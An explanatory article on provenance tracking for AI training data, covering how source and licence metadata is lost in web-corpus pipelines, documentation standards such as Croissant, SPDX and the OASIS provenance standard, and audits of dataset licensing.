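# Provenance tracking for AI training data and its uses for safety

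## What is the provenance of a training corpus, and how does it get lost?

Provenance tracking for AI training data is the practice of recording where the data came from, who made it, on what terms others may use it and what happened to it before training. The idea predates today's language models. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) notes that the size of an image is metadata (data about data) but not provenance, since it doesn't show where the image came from.

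A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, on a huge and broad training corpus. In post-training, developers then use smaller datasets and feedback to shape how the model behaves. The research institute Ai2 pretrained its open model Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) says 76% of the corpus was ordinary web pages. Nobody keeps a source list by hand for a corpus that large. Programs fetch, clean and copy the documents, and each program passes on whatever its programmers thought the next one would need.

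### One article's route into a corpus

In an invented example, a reporter publishes an article about a river flood on a regional newspaper's website in March 2019. The page has a headline, a byline, a date and a link to the government report behind the story. The text is available under a Creative Commons licence, as stated in a note at the bottom. A licence is the rights holder's statement of what others may do with a work, and this one lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the reporter.

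License terms can be unclear even on the live page. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents an openly licensed corpus, describes a manual check of the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most text. The corpus kept the 537 domains where the check confirmed that the Creative Commons mark covered all the text, not just an embedded picture or part of the site.

In October 2021 a crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, reaches the article. It belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive is the usual raw material for pretraining. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes three kinds of file that a crawl produces. WARC files hold the page as the server sent it, WAT files hold metadata and links, and WET files hold only the body text. Little is lost at this point, but the crawler cut files off at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has cut them off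 at 5 MiB since, so a licence note at the bottom of a very long page may be missing.

The serious losses start when software strips the page to plain text. C4, an early and widely used corpus, started from the body text and kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation, which headlines, bylines and date lines seldom have. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of markup in training corpora, identifies that rule as the largest single cause of lost structure in C4. Meta's Llama 3 pipeline deleted Markdown, a simple notation for headings and links, because it hurt performance. Deleting it removes the address from a link to a government report, for example.

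Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compared four well-known web pipelines and found that none of them extracts structured metadata such as the publication date. The web address and the crawl date usually survive, because Common Crawl writes them at the head of each plain-text record. The only date the corpus has for the flood article is therefore 2021, the year it was crawled. This loss is technically avoidable, since the Common Pile's builders wrote their own extraction code, which puts the title and byline at the top of each text.

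Filters remove most pages. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents and discarded 84.6% of them, including pages that came from blocklisted sites, were the wrong length, were full of symbols or weren't in English. The flood article passes, and filtering doesn't have to damage its own record. But unless the developer logs the rejections, nobody can see later that the filter threw out, for example, the newspaper's other 900 pages as spam.

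Deduplication can make the record wrong as well as incomplete. By now the article has turned up in several crawls and on two aggregator sites. Ai2 removed exact copies by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from each text, which cut the pool from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion documents. It then grouped near-identical pages and kept the one with the latest crawl date from each group, which left 9.8 billion. If the crawler visited an aggregator last, the record keeps the aggregator's address instead of the original publisher's.

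Deduplication can preserve provenance. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, reduced 786 million texts to 111 million unique ones and kept the addresses, dates and frequency of all captures of each remaining text.

The surviving texts then go into a dataset, a set of files in which each record holds a text and a few fields about it. In Together's *RedPajama Data 1T*, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's LLaMA model, those fields include address, timestamp, source and language. The chip company Cerebras (2023) cleaned and deduplicated RedPajama and released the result as SlimPajama, in which the only metadata left is the name of a subset, for example "RedPajamaCommonCrawl". The other fields are lost in the function Cerebras uses to read the documents, which takes only the text and passes on an empty pair of brackets as metadata. The flood article's record in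 SlimPajama therefore shows only that the article came from the web.

Developers then merge datasets into corpora. Ai2 drew the Olmo 3 training mix from its *Dolma 3 Pool*, which combines Ai2's own web and PDF collections with code and mathematics pages from Hugging Face (a company that hosts datasets and models), scientific papers via RedPajama, and Wikipedia via an older Ai2 corpus. The pool as a whole carries one licence, but that licence cannot determine the terms on which a newspaper offered an article three mergers earlier.

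If a document keeps even one pointer to its source, users can recover much of its lost provenance. Ai2 (2023) noted that the record numbers in the first Dolma corpus match Common Crawl's archive files, so a user can recover the original page.

During training, a program splits the text into tokens, mixes it with billions of other documents and adjusts the model's weights after each batch. The finished parameters "do not link back to the training data by default", as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues write in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of 95 publications. Even Ai2, which is unusually open, describes the training mixes it releases as reconstructions of the data its training runs sampled.

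### The same history in W3C PROV

PROV is a general vocabulary for writing such histories down so that machines can exchange them. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a page or a file. An activity happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent (a person, an organisation, a piece of software) bears some responsibility for what happened. In PROV's text notation, and with the filtering and deduplication folded into one activity, the flood article's history looks like this (a dash marks an optional detail left out):

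```
entity(ex:article, [dcterms:title="River breaks its banks"])
agent(ex:reporter)
wasAttributedTo(ex:article, ex:reporter)

agent(ex:commoncrawl)
activity(ex:crawl)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:crawl, ex:commoncrawl, -)
used(ex:crawl, ex:article, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:capture, ex:crawl, -)

used(ex:extract, ex:capture, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:text, ex:extract, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:text, ex:article)

used(ex:clean, ex:text, -)
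wasGeneratedBy(ex:dataset, ex:clean, -)
used(ex:merge, ex:dataset, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:corpus, ex:merge, -)
used(ex:train, ex:corpus, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:model, ex:train, -)
```

The PROV vocabulary treats each version of a web page as a separate entity, linked to an entity for the page in general. If a newspaper corrects an article in 2022, a corpus collected in 2021 still contains the uncorrected text, and the provenance record can show that.

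The other feature is the strict definition of derivation, which requires that one thing influence the other. An activity can therefore use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. In the standard's example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, the lines above establish that training used the article and produced the model, but record-keeping cannot show whether the article affected the model.

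### Levels of record, claims and proofs

The PROV lines describe a single item, and few developers keep records that detailed for billions of documents. More often, one record covers a whole dataset. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the record for each component of a corpus include at least its sources, collection method, licences and restrictions, processing steps, and the versions used in training.

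A record for the model then links those versions to a particular training run. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on the further training of DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a working system in which each of five stages, from training to evaluation, writes a manifest. One copy goes in a central registry and another sits beside the files it describes, so the record moves with the model.

Lineage, the chain of parent datasets or models, connects these levels, and gaps in it have measurable effects. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) followed Omni-MATH, a test set of 4,406 mathematics problems, into post-training datasets. One path runs through DeepScaleR and then Skywork to SYNTHETIC-2, which contains 1,014 of the test problems. A developer who trains a model on SYNTHETIC-2 without knowing its lineage will get an inflated score on Omni-MATH.

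All of these records are claims. If a field contains a newspaper's address, some program wrote it there, and anyone who can edit the file can replace it. PROV allows records about records, so a reader can at least find out who made a claim, but proof requires cryptography.

A cryptographic hash changes if any bit of the file changes, so a developer who hashes the flood article on arrival and gets the same result a year later knows that the text is intact. A digital signature, made with a publisher's or curator's secret key, lets others check which key holder vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American and allied agencies, recommends both, along with a signed provenance database that accepts new entries but never overwrites old ones.

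The proof covers only what happened after somebody made the hash or signature. If the record already wrongly listed the aggregator's address as the source, cryptography will preserve that mistake. Even if the newspaper signed its page, the signature would match only the page's exact bytes, so it couldn't verify the stripped text that the pipeline produces.

An investigator without records can try to work backwards from the finished model. Training data attribution estimates which examples caused a given output, and membership inference estimates from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in its corpus. Both methods can be wrong. *DebugLM* (2026) calls existing attribution methods computationally burdensome, approximate and unstable when a model has gone through several training stages.

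They also don't remove the need for records. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) presents a method for matching code generated by a model to its likely sources. The method needs access to the training corpus, as well as author and licence metadata for every snippet it retrieves. Applied to SlimPajama, it could find the flood article and still not identify the newspaper. It could not be used at all for most commercial models because, as Hohensinner and colleagues observe, the large developers keep the origins of their data secret.

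### Who wants provenance, and for what

Creators have called most loudly for provenance. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) sums up their demands as compensation, control and credit. Artists and writers want to know whether a model learned from their work, to be able to refuse, and to be credited and paid fairly if they agree.

Developers need provenance records to know which licences bind them, what languages and subjects a dataset covers, and whether machine-written text has leaked into it. Researchers who study models, or use them as research tools, cannot interpret their results well without knowing what the models learned from. Security teams care about provenance because an attacker who can change the data can change the model. The NSA wants provenance logs so that defenders can find the source of a malicious change.

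Existing tools were developed separately, and Longpre and colleagues mainly argue that each solves only one part of the problem. Techniques that embed signed origin information in a media file can be checked, but they suit single images or recordings better than compilations, and they omit most of what a developer needs to know, such as privacy or intended use. Opt-out signals, which are machine-readable statements that a site or work is off limits for training, convey little beyond consent, and a crawler can ignore them. Documentation standards hold far more detail but depend on whoever fills in the form.

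Libraries that collect such information trade coverage against accuracy. Common Crawl is wide and reliable but has little detail, while Hugging Face is vast but its crowdsourced documentation is often wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative is accurate but small because experts do the work by hand. It comes out best in this comparison, which its own researchers made. They propose joining the existing standards into one framework, with structured, verifiable records that still identify the data's sources each time it is repackaged.

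Longpre and colleagues concede that provenance standards "do not address AI risks directly" but call them a key prerequisite to assessing those risks. They also warn that a poor standard could give a false sense of security. The prerequisite claim is plausible, but they do not test it, and there are reasons to doubt that it holds in every case.

The two groups of users need different parts of the record. The reporter needs the byline and the licence, which software usually removes when it strips the page. A team that suspects tampering needs the address and the time of capture, which often survive until somebody repackages the dataset. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that for a model trained on a web crawl, the list of addresses matters less than whether the developer obtained the content lawfully. For someone looking for a planted page, the addresses matter more.

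A harder problem is that people who plant bad data, unlike creators who want credit, have every reason not to label it truthfully. Even a text with a true label and a permissive licence may still teach a model something dangerous. Tools built for rights therefore have to be assessed separately for each safety use: dealing with poisoned data, dangerous capabilities, bias, and traits that one model passes on to another.

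## What do dataset documentation standards record?

The simplest provenance tool is a form that a dataset's creators fill in. In 2018 three groups of researchers proposed such forms, all meant for people to read. Since then, companies and standards bodies have designed records that programs can search, compare and act on.

### Documents for people

Timnit Gebru and colleagues took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform and what they are for. A datasheet is a list of questions about why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what uses they recommend, and how they distribute and maintain it. Several questions concern provenance directly. The creators state when they collected the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether they kept the raw data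 along with the cleaned version. Gebru and colleagues advised against automating the form, because they wanted creators to think about each answer.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a narrower document in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). A data statement covers the variety of language in a dataset, the backgrounds of the speakers and of the annotators (the people who label the data), and the setting in which people spoke or wrote. A hospital could see that a system for sorting patients' complaints was trained only on text from young American users of a social network. Anyone who builds a dataset from older ones attaches the older data statements as an appendix, so the format also records lineage. This works for a dataset built from two others, but a corpus built from hundreds would need an appendix that few people would read, and any source dataset without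 a statement would leave a gap.

Sarah Holland and colleagues modelled their Dataset Nutrition Label (2018) on the nutrition labels on food. People write some parts of the label, such as the description and source, and software computes others, such as summary statistics and correlations between columns. Google's data cards, which Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues introduced in 2022, arrange information in layers, so a reader can stop at a one-line fact or go on to the reasoning behind a decision. Hugging Face calls the page that accompanies each dataset on its site a dataset card. The card combines free prose with a short machine-readable header that gives details such as the licence and language.

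Prose suits questions whose answers nobody can foresee. For example, a datasheet can explain that a curator left out a forum because spammers had overrun it. But a developer who merges 200 datasets needs a program to merge their explanations too, and no program can do that reliably when they are written in prose.

### Records for programs

Croissant is a metadata format from MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. It builds on schema.org, the vocabulary that search engines use to index web content (*Croissant*, 2024). Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, describes three layers in a Croissant file: general facts about the dataset, a list of its files, and a description of the records and fields inside them. The last two let a training program load an unfamiliar dataset without custom code. Croissant has probably spread more because of this convenience than because of provenance.

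Croissant's responsible-AI extension adds fields for matters such as bias, labelling and personal information. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format* (2024) explains that its designers started from existing documentation frameworks. According to MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification*, the fields for biases, limitations and social impact come from Hugging Face's documentation, and the field for data collection comes from Kaggle, another dataset host. Croissant therefore keeps much of the older, human-readable style of documentation as free text in labelled fields. A program can find the field for biases and copy its text, but it can't calculate with it.

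Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, lets programs read more about a dataset's permissions and lineage. It describes permissions with the Data Use Ontology, a set of codes from genomics such as "General Research Use", and ODRL, a W3C language for writing detailed usage policies. It describes lineage with PROV's entities, activities and agents. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that helped write the update, expects this to give users a complete chain of custody.

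Software makers faced a similar problem earlier, because a program may contain hundreds of components written by other people. They list them in a software bill of materials. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for such lists, gained dataset and AI profiles in version 3.0 (2024). The dataset profile has fields for the collection process, preprocessing, noise, known bias, sensitive personal information and intended use. The AI profile covers a model's training, its limitations and its safety risk, which the supplier rates from low to serious. A "trained on" relationship links the model to its datasets.

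CycloneDX, a rival format from the security non-profit OWASP, added a machine-learning bill of materials in version 1.5 (2023). It treats both models and datasets as components. A model's entry can include a model card and references to its training data, and a dataset's entry can name its owners and custodians. A pedigree field can list a component's ancestors. Security teams already search bills of materials to find every product that contains a vulnerable software component. If someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, the same search could find every model trained on it.

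### The OASIS standard

IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes how IBM and 18 other companies wrote common metadata for the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies. The metadata is meant to help organisations considering a dataset decide whether it is suitable and whether they can lawfully use it. In 2025 the standards body OASIS formed a committee to develop the standards further, with backing from Cisco, Microsoft and the NSA, among others.

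Lisa Bobbitt of Cisco co-chairs the committee. Bobbitt, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, lists the eight areas that the alliance identified: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. OASIS's *Naming for DP Model and Specification* (2025) shows how the alliance's version 1.0.0, the committee's starting point, divides the fields into three groups:

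- Source: the issuer of the dataset.
- Provenance: format, method of generation, period of generation, origin and geography of origin.
- Use: confidentiality classification, consents, copyright, patent, trademark, licence, intended purpose, privacy-enhancing tools, and the places where users may or may not process and store the data.

Twelve of these 18 entries fall under use, counting permitted and forbidden places separately. The entries on processing record where a company may process the data, not how the data has been processed, so they are easy to misread.

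The committee also set the standard's scope to favour rights and compliance. OASIS's *Call for Participation* excludes tags for misinformation, on the grounds that users should judge that with other tools. OASIS's committee page distinguishes the standard, which documents the origin and permitted use of data, from work on AI bills of materials, which deals with security.

OASIS planned to publish the final version by late 2025, but the committee did not vote on a first draft until spring 2026. Bobbitt (2026) put the draft to eight voting members in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*. Six voted yes, all from Cisco, IBM or the data company Blue Street Data. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) then opened the draft of 7 May to public review until 12 June. The invitation describes the draft as a way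 to track the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data. Hagen (2026), an editor of the draft, logged one reader's comments on 30 May in *Receipt of dps-prov-meta-0-1-csdpr-01 feedback from Thomas Schmidt* and promised that the committee would consider them after the review closed. The May draft could therefore still change and was not yet an OASIS standard.

More formats are coming. In October NISO (2026), an American standards body for libraries and publishers, announced a metadata model for provenance and attribution in AI systems. The formats aren't always easy to combine. Croissant adopted PROV, but when the Data & Trust Alliance mapped its own fields to PROV, it found minimal overlap.

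### A dataset with two parents

Suppose a laboratory builds Flood QA, a set of questions and answers about floods, from two datasets. One contains newspaper articles, including the reporter's story about the river, and the other contains posts from a forum for boat owners.

| | Regional News 2021 | River Forum 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Permitted uses | Commercial and non-commercial | Non-commercial |
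| Duty | Credit the source | Credit the source |
| Warnings | Names flood victims; article dates are crawl dates | Safety advice is anonymous and unchecked |

The record below follows the style of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*. It omits the opening lines, which define prefixes such as `rai`, and the description of the fields in each row. It also shortens the hash.

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
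  "@id": "ex:flood-qa",
  "name": "Flood QA",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "creator": {"@type": "sc:Organization", "name": "Example River Lab"},
  "datePublished": "2026-03-02",
  "license": "spdx:CC-BY-NC-4.0",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": [
    {"@id": "ex:regional-news-2021"},
    {"@id": "ex:river-forum-2024"}
  ],
  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
    "@type": "prov:Activity",
    "name": "Merge parents and write questions",
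    "prov:endedAtTime": "2026-02-20T16:00:00Z"
  },
  "rai:personalSensitiveInformation": "Names of flood victims",
  "rai:dataLimitations": [
    "Article dates are crawl dates",
    "Forum safety advice is anonymous and unchecked"
  ],
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "flood-qa.jsonl",
    "encodingFormat": "application/jsonl",
    "sha256": "9c1f...e07a"
  }]
}
```

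A person could type the licence and warnings by hand, but a program could also work them out by following the two `wasDerivedFrom` links and applying three rules:

```
permitted(child) = permitted(A) ∩ permitted(B)
duties(child)    = duties(A) ∪ duties(B)
warnings(child)  = (warnings(A) ∪ warnings(B) − resolved) ∪ new
```

The laboratory may do only what both sources permit (the intersection, ∩), so it may not use the data commercially. It must meet every duty attached to either source (the union, ∪), so it must credit both. CC BY-NC 4.0 fits these terms.

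A program that applies the licence rules must treat a missing licence as unknown, since an empty field does not grant permission. It must also be able to report that no licence fits a combination of datasets. For example, if the newspaper dataset carried CC BY-SA 4.0, any adaptation the laboratory published would have to carry the same terms, which allow commercial use. The forum's licence forbids commercial use, so the laboratory could not lawfully publish an adaptation that blended the two.

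Warnings are harder because they should disappear only when someone has dealt with the problem and recorded how. If the laboratory deletes the victims' names, its record should identify the software that did so. After testing the alliance's standard, IBM similarly recommended replacing a field about whether data is anonymised with the name of the privacy tool. Creators would need to know several legal definitions of anonymisation to answer the yes-or-no question accurately, but they do know what software they ran.

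The union of the parents' warnings also misses dangers that arise from combining the datasets. The articles name flood victims, and the forum posts may reveal where particular people moor their boats, so someone could use the two together to find a victim. Neither parent's record includes that warning, and only a person or program that examined the merged data could add it under "new". After five generations, a dataset might also have dozens of warnings, many about a handful of rows, and a reader couldn't tell which ones unless the record also stated how much of the data came from each parent.

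### Which fields help with safety

Many of the fields in these standards have a use in both kinds of work.

| Field | Use for rights | Use for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, copyright, patent, trademark | What others may do with the data | None directly |
| Consents, storage and processing places | Compliance with privacy law | Little |
| Issuer and origin | Whom to credit or ask | Whom to investigate |
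| Parent datasets | Terms that pass to the child | Contamination that passes to the child |
| Intended use | Compliance with the licence | Uses for which the data is unsuitable |
| Method of generation | Whether a person may have a claim | Whether a model wrote the text |
| Period of generation | Which terms were in force | Whether an attack fell within it |
| Personal information | Duties to the people concerned | What a trained model might leak |
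| Biases and limitations | None directly | Which failures to test for |
| File hash | Which version the licence covers | Whether the file has changed |

These fields are too coarse for a safety team. A single licence can sensibly cover a million documents, but an attacker may have altered only 200 of them.

A sample MLCommons record for an image dataset gives one hash for a metadata file and another for the archive that holds the images, but none for the individual images. If somebody swaps one image, the archive's hash will no longer match, but a team without a clean copy can't tell which image changed. Storing a hash for every item takes little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for the 9.8 billion documents left after Ai2's deduplication would fill about 314 gigabytes, a small amount compared with the text itself.

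The OASIS committee plans to add tags for tables and columns, as well as for whole datasets. Column tags help with privacy because a company can mark the column that holds home addresses. They don't separate poisoned documents from clean ones, because each document is a row and a tag on the text column covers every row.

Collection times have the same weakness. The alliance's schema records a single generation period for the whole dataset, which for a web corpus could span several years. An investigator who knows that attackers controlled a website for three days in June needs the capture time of each page. Common Crawl supplies those times, but a dataset-level record has no place to list them for nine billion pages.

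If a developer knows which version of a filter let a harmful page through, they can recheck everything that version approved. Datasheets include a question about whether the cleaning software is available, SPDX has a field for preprocessing, and a Croissant activity can name the software involved. None of the three requires the software's version number or settings.

Lastly, the standards don't identify individual contributors. Croissant's extension has fields for annotators' demographics, which help researchers look for bias but don't help a security team find an account that submitted 5,000 mislabelled examples. Publishing names would endanger contributors' privacy, but a curator could give each contributor a stable code and keep the list matching codes to names private.

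The existing formats allow all of this. A curator can attach PROV statements to a single file in a Croissant record, or add columns for hashes, times and contributor codes to the dataset itself. But few curators will do this while the standards leave it optional and buyers don't ask for it.

### How many datasets have records, and how full they are

Croissant has spread quickly. When version 1.1 came out, the Open Data Institute counted more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face. That number is weak evidence of careful documentation, because Hugging Face generates the metadata automatically. CKAN, open-source software for data portals, can also map a portal's existing entries to Croissant. Software can reliably fill in file names, formats, column types and hashes, but it can't fill in why a curator rejected a source or which groups of people are missing from the data.

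Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou measured completeness more directly in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), a study of 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for use, which covers social impact, bias and limitations, is the most useful for safety but had the smallest share of the text. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that calls for better documentation had led to uneven adoption, and that the problems were worst in collections that combine hundreds of datasets.

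NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, already required a Croissant file with every submission to its datasets track, and this year it also made the responsible-AI metadata compulsory. Researchers want to publish there, so the rule should lead them to fill in many fields they would otherwise leave empty. It gives them less reason to fill them in well, since a vague sentence about possible bias may satisfy the requirement.

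Companies have a different incentive, which is speed. According to the OASIS charter, IBM's tests of the alliance's standard found that clearance time fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own data. IBM acknowledges in its case study that simultaneous changes in technology and process also contributed. Faster clearance improves safety only if reviewers still catch the problems they caught before, which these figures don't measure.

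### Do self-reported records give false assurance?

Neatly organized documentation can still contain errors, and its neatness may make readers trust it more. IBM found that public provenance information was sometimes incorrect or missing, and its staff had to follow up by hand. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that catalogues open datasets, says datasets need governance to ensure that their claimed licences and provenance are valid. Audits have found high error rates in licence labels.

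Errors may go unnoticed even in a field that is easy to check. In MLCommons' published sample record, the values labelled as SHA-256 hashes have 32 hexadecimal digits, but a real SHA-256 hash has 64. This is the only field in the record that a simple program could have tested. The record is just an illustration and the mistake did no harm, but developers copy from the record.

Automation makes the objection stronger. If a program computes a derived dataset's licence and warnings from the records of its source datasets, a false entry for one dataset spreads to every dataset derived from it, and each new record looks as though somebody had worked it out separately. The Open Data Institute expects AI agents to use these fields to check whether they may use a dataset. An agent can check only whether the recorded terms allow the use, and those terms may be false.

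People who build the standards reply that a claim in a standard form is at least easier to test than one in prose. In *Tiny model, full provenance*, Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) make this case for Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project for provenance records. Sourcelume publishes each claim in a shared format at a stable identifier, where other people can look it up, compare it and count it. Nierbeck and Goodyear write that it "does not decide whether anyone's licensing claims are true".

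Machine-readable records are good for catching honest mistakes. If two records give different licences for the same parent dataset, a program can quickly flag the conflict, which people would easily miss in two PDF files. The records are less effective against deception, because a careful liar will make them agree with one another. A liar who publishes a false claim can be held to it later, but only if an outsider has evidence to compare it with.

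Sourcelume consists of a specification, a registry that stores the records and serves them to other programs, and tools that make documentation a step in building a dataset or model. Its first record type describes a dataset's origin, chain of custody and licence. The developers tried it on DFM Mímir, a Danish training corpus, and checked the corpus dataset by dataset against the tables in its producer's report. This shows that the format can describe a real corpus, but it doesn't test whether the report was right.

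A second type of record describes models. The producer lists the identifier of each training dataset, its token count and its share of the total, and marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. The shares would help readers weigh the accumulated warnings, since they could see whether a doubtful parent dataset supplied 40% of the corpus or 0.01%. The "undisclosed" option is also useful because it distinguishes a refusal to disclose from an oversight.

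The project demonstrates the second type with a sample repository containing a tiny model, so that anyone can watch the record being created. A small model is a sensible place to start because a small team can account for everything that went into it. Nierbeck and Goodyear believe the larger producers could do the same, since they "know exactly what they trained on". These producers do know which files they used, but they know much less about what the files contain. A producer who trained on SlimPajama, for example, could honestly mark the disclosure as complete without knowing where most of the text came from.

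## What have audits of dataset licences found?

Outsiders can test licences more easily than any other part of a provenance record, because the original source usually states its terms in public. An auditor chooses some datasets, often the most downloaded ones, traces each back through every repackaging to where the data was first published, and compares the terms there with the licence on the copy that developers download. The results matter even to a safety team with no interest in copyright, because they are the best evidence of how well any label stays attached to data as people copy it.

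### Tracing datasets by hand

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that includes lawyers and AI researchers, conducted the first large audit. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 datasets used for fine-tuning, a form of post-training.

For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, an index of machine-learning research. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by permitted use and noted whether each one required credit or required derivatives to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest. They also recorded facts that company lawyers weigh in doubtful cases, such as where the text came from and whether its creator is a competitor.

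The three sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. (The project's web page, MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Data Provenance for AI*, gives "68%+".) After tracing, the annotators still had no licence for 30%, so more than half of the missing licences existed but had been lost between the authors and the hosting site.

*A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), the journal version, also gives an error rate of more than 50%. The rate varied widely between sites in the counts that Mahari and colleagues published. Hugging Face gave a licence for 569 of the datasets and put 309 of them (54%) in the wrong category, compared with 33% for GitHub and 14% for Papers with Code. Hugging Face listed 462 datasets as open to commercial use, but the creators of 122 of these had allowed only non-commercial or academic use.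 Contributors had often applied the licence for a project's code to its data.

The annotators counted OpenAI's terms of use, which made up 12.3% of the licences, as non-commercial. These terms forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs of OpenAI's models. They are a contract, so they may not bind someone who only downloaded the dataset and never dealt with OpenAI.

### Terms at the source

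*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets. This time the audit covered both the licence on each dataset and the terms of the websites and models that supplied its contents. The table gives the amount of text in tokens and the amount of speech and video in hours.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
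| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content whose dataset licence is inconsistent with its source's terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |

For text, the restriction often arises because a model such as OpenAI's generated some of the data. For speech and video, it mostly comes from YouTube, which supplied about 70% of the hours. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even for videos whose makers chose a permissive licence. A record that gives only the maker's licence would be accurate but omit this restriction.

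Longpre and colleagues leave open whether such terms are enforceable. A developer may reasonably decide to ignore them, but can't make that decision if they see only the dataset's licence.

### Tracing by machine

Tracing by hand is slow and expensive. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, gave 216 datasets to professional lawyers, who took about 40 minutes and cost $207 per dataset. A software agent that the same researchers built at the Korean company LG took 53 seconds and cost 29 cents.

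The agent reads a dataset's web page, lists the datasets, models and software that went into it, and repeats the search for each of those until it finds nothing new. Its lists of components scored 81% for overlap with a reference answer, against 64% for the lawyers. LG tested its own product against answers that its own panel of legal experts had agreed on, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS* says that lawyers check the published findings and that error-free results aren't yet possible.

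Starting from 3,612 datasets, the agent reached 17,429 items, in one case through 16 levels of ancestry. It scores each item from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on up to 14 legal criteria. A dataset's overall score then uses the worst result anywhere in its ancestry:

```
R_agg(x) = Σ_c  w_c · min { R_c(d) : d in D(x) }
```

Here D(x) is the dataset x together with everything upstream of it, R_c(d) is item d's score on criterion c, and w_c is that criterion's weight. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences appeared to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still passed when everything upstream was included. UltraFeedback, a post-training dataset with an MIT licence, failed because its upstream sources include GPT-4 and Common Crawl.

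Taking the minimum makes the test very strict. A doubtful source lowers the score equally whether it supplied one row or half the data, so almost any dataset derived from a web crawl will fail. That is probably too cautious for a company deciding whether it can sell a product, but a team looking for planted data might want a rule this strict, because an attacker needs to compromise only one source.

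### From datasets to applications

A dataset's licence terms can also be lost at two later steps, when developers train a model on the dataset and when they build an application on the model. A team at Queen's University in Canada has studied both steps in three audits. The researchers link datasets to models through the tags that publishers fill in on Hugging Face. They then search GitHub for applications that name those models, and analyse the code to confirm that it loads them.

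Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, call the gradual loss of obligations along this route licence drift. They checked 362,424 links between a model and an application and found a licence conflict in 35.5%. In most of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive licence such as MIT, which allows almost anything. Machine-learning licences are a newer type that forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass the prohibitions on.

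The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules it was 3.2%, and under rules from an earlier study it was 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues reply that the older rules were written for ordinary software and don't account for the prohibitions in machine-learning licences. This is a good reason to prefer their rules, but their figure may still be too high. An application that loads a model by its Hugging Face name can download the model when it runs instead of including a copy. In that case the developer redistributes nothing, so conditions on redistribution may not apply.

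The team's next audit dealt with permissive licences, which also have conditions. Anyone who passes on a work under the MIT licence must include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) defines permissive washing as labelling something free to use while leaving these out. The team assembled 124,278 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model and an application, and examined the items with permissive labels.

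| | Permissively labelled items | Without the full licence text |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 96.5% |
| Models | 4,077 | 95.8% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 8.1% |

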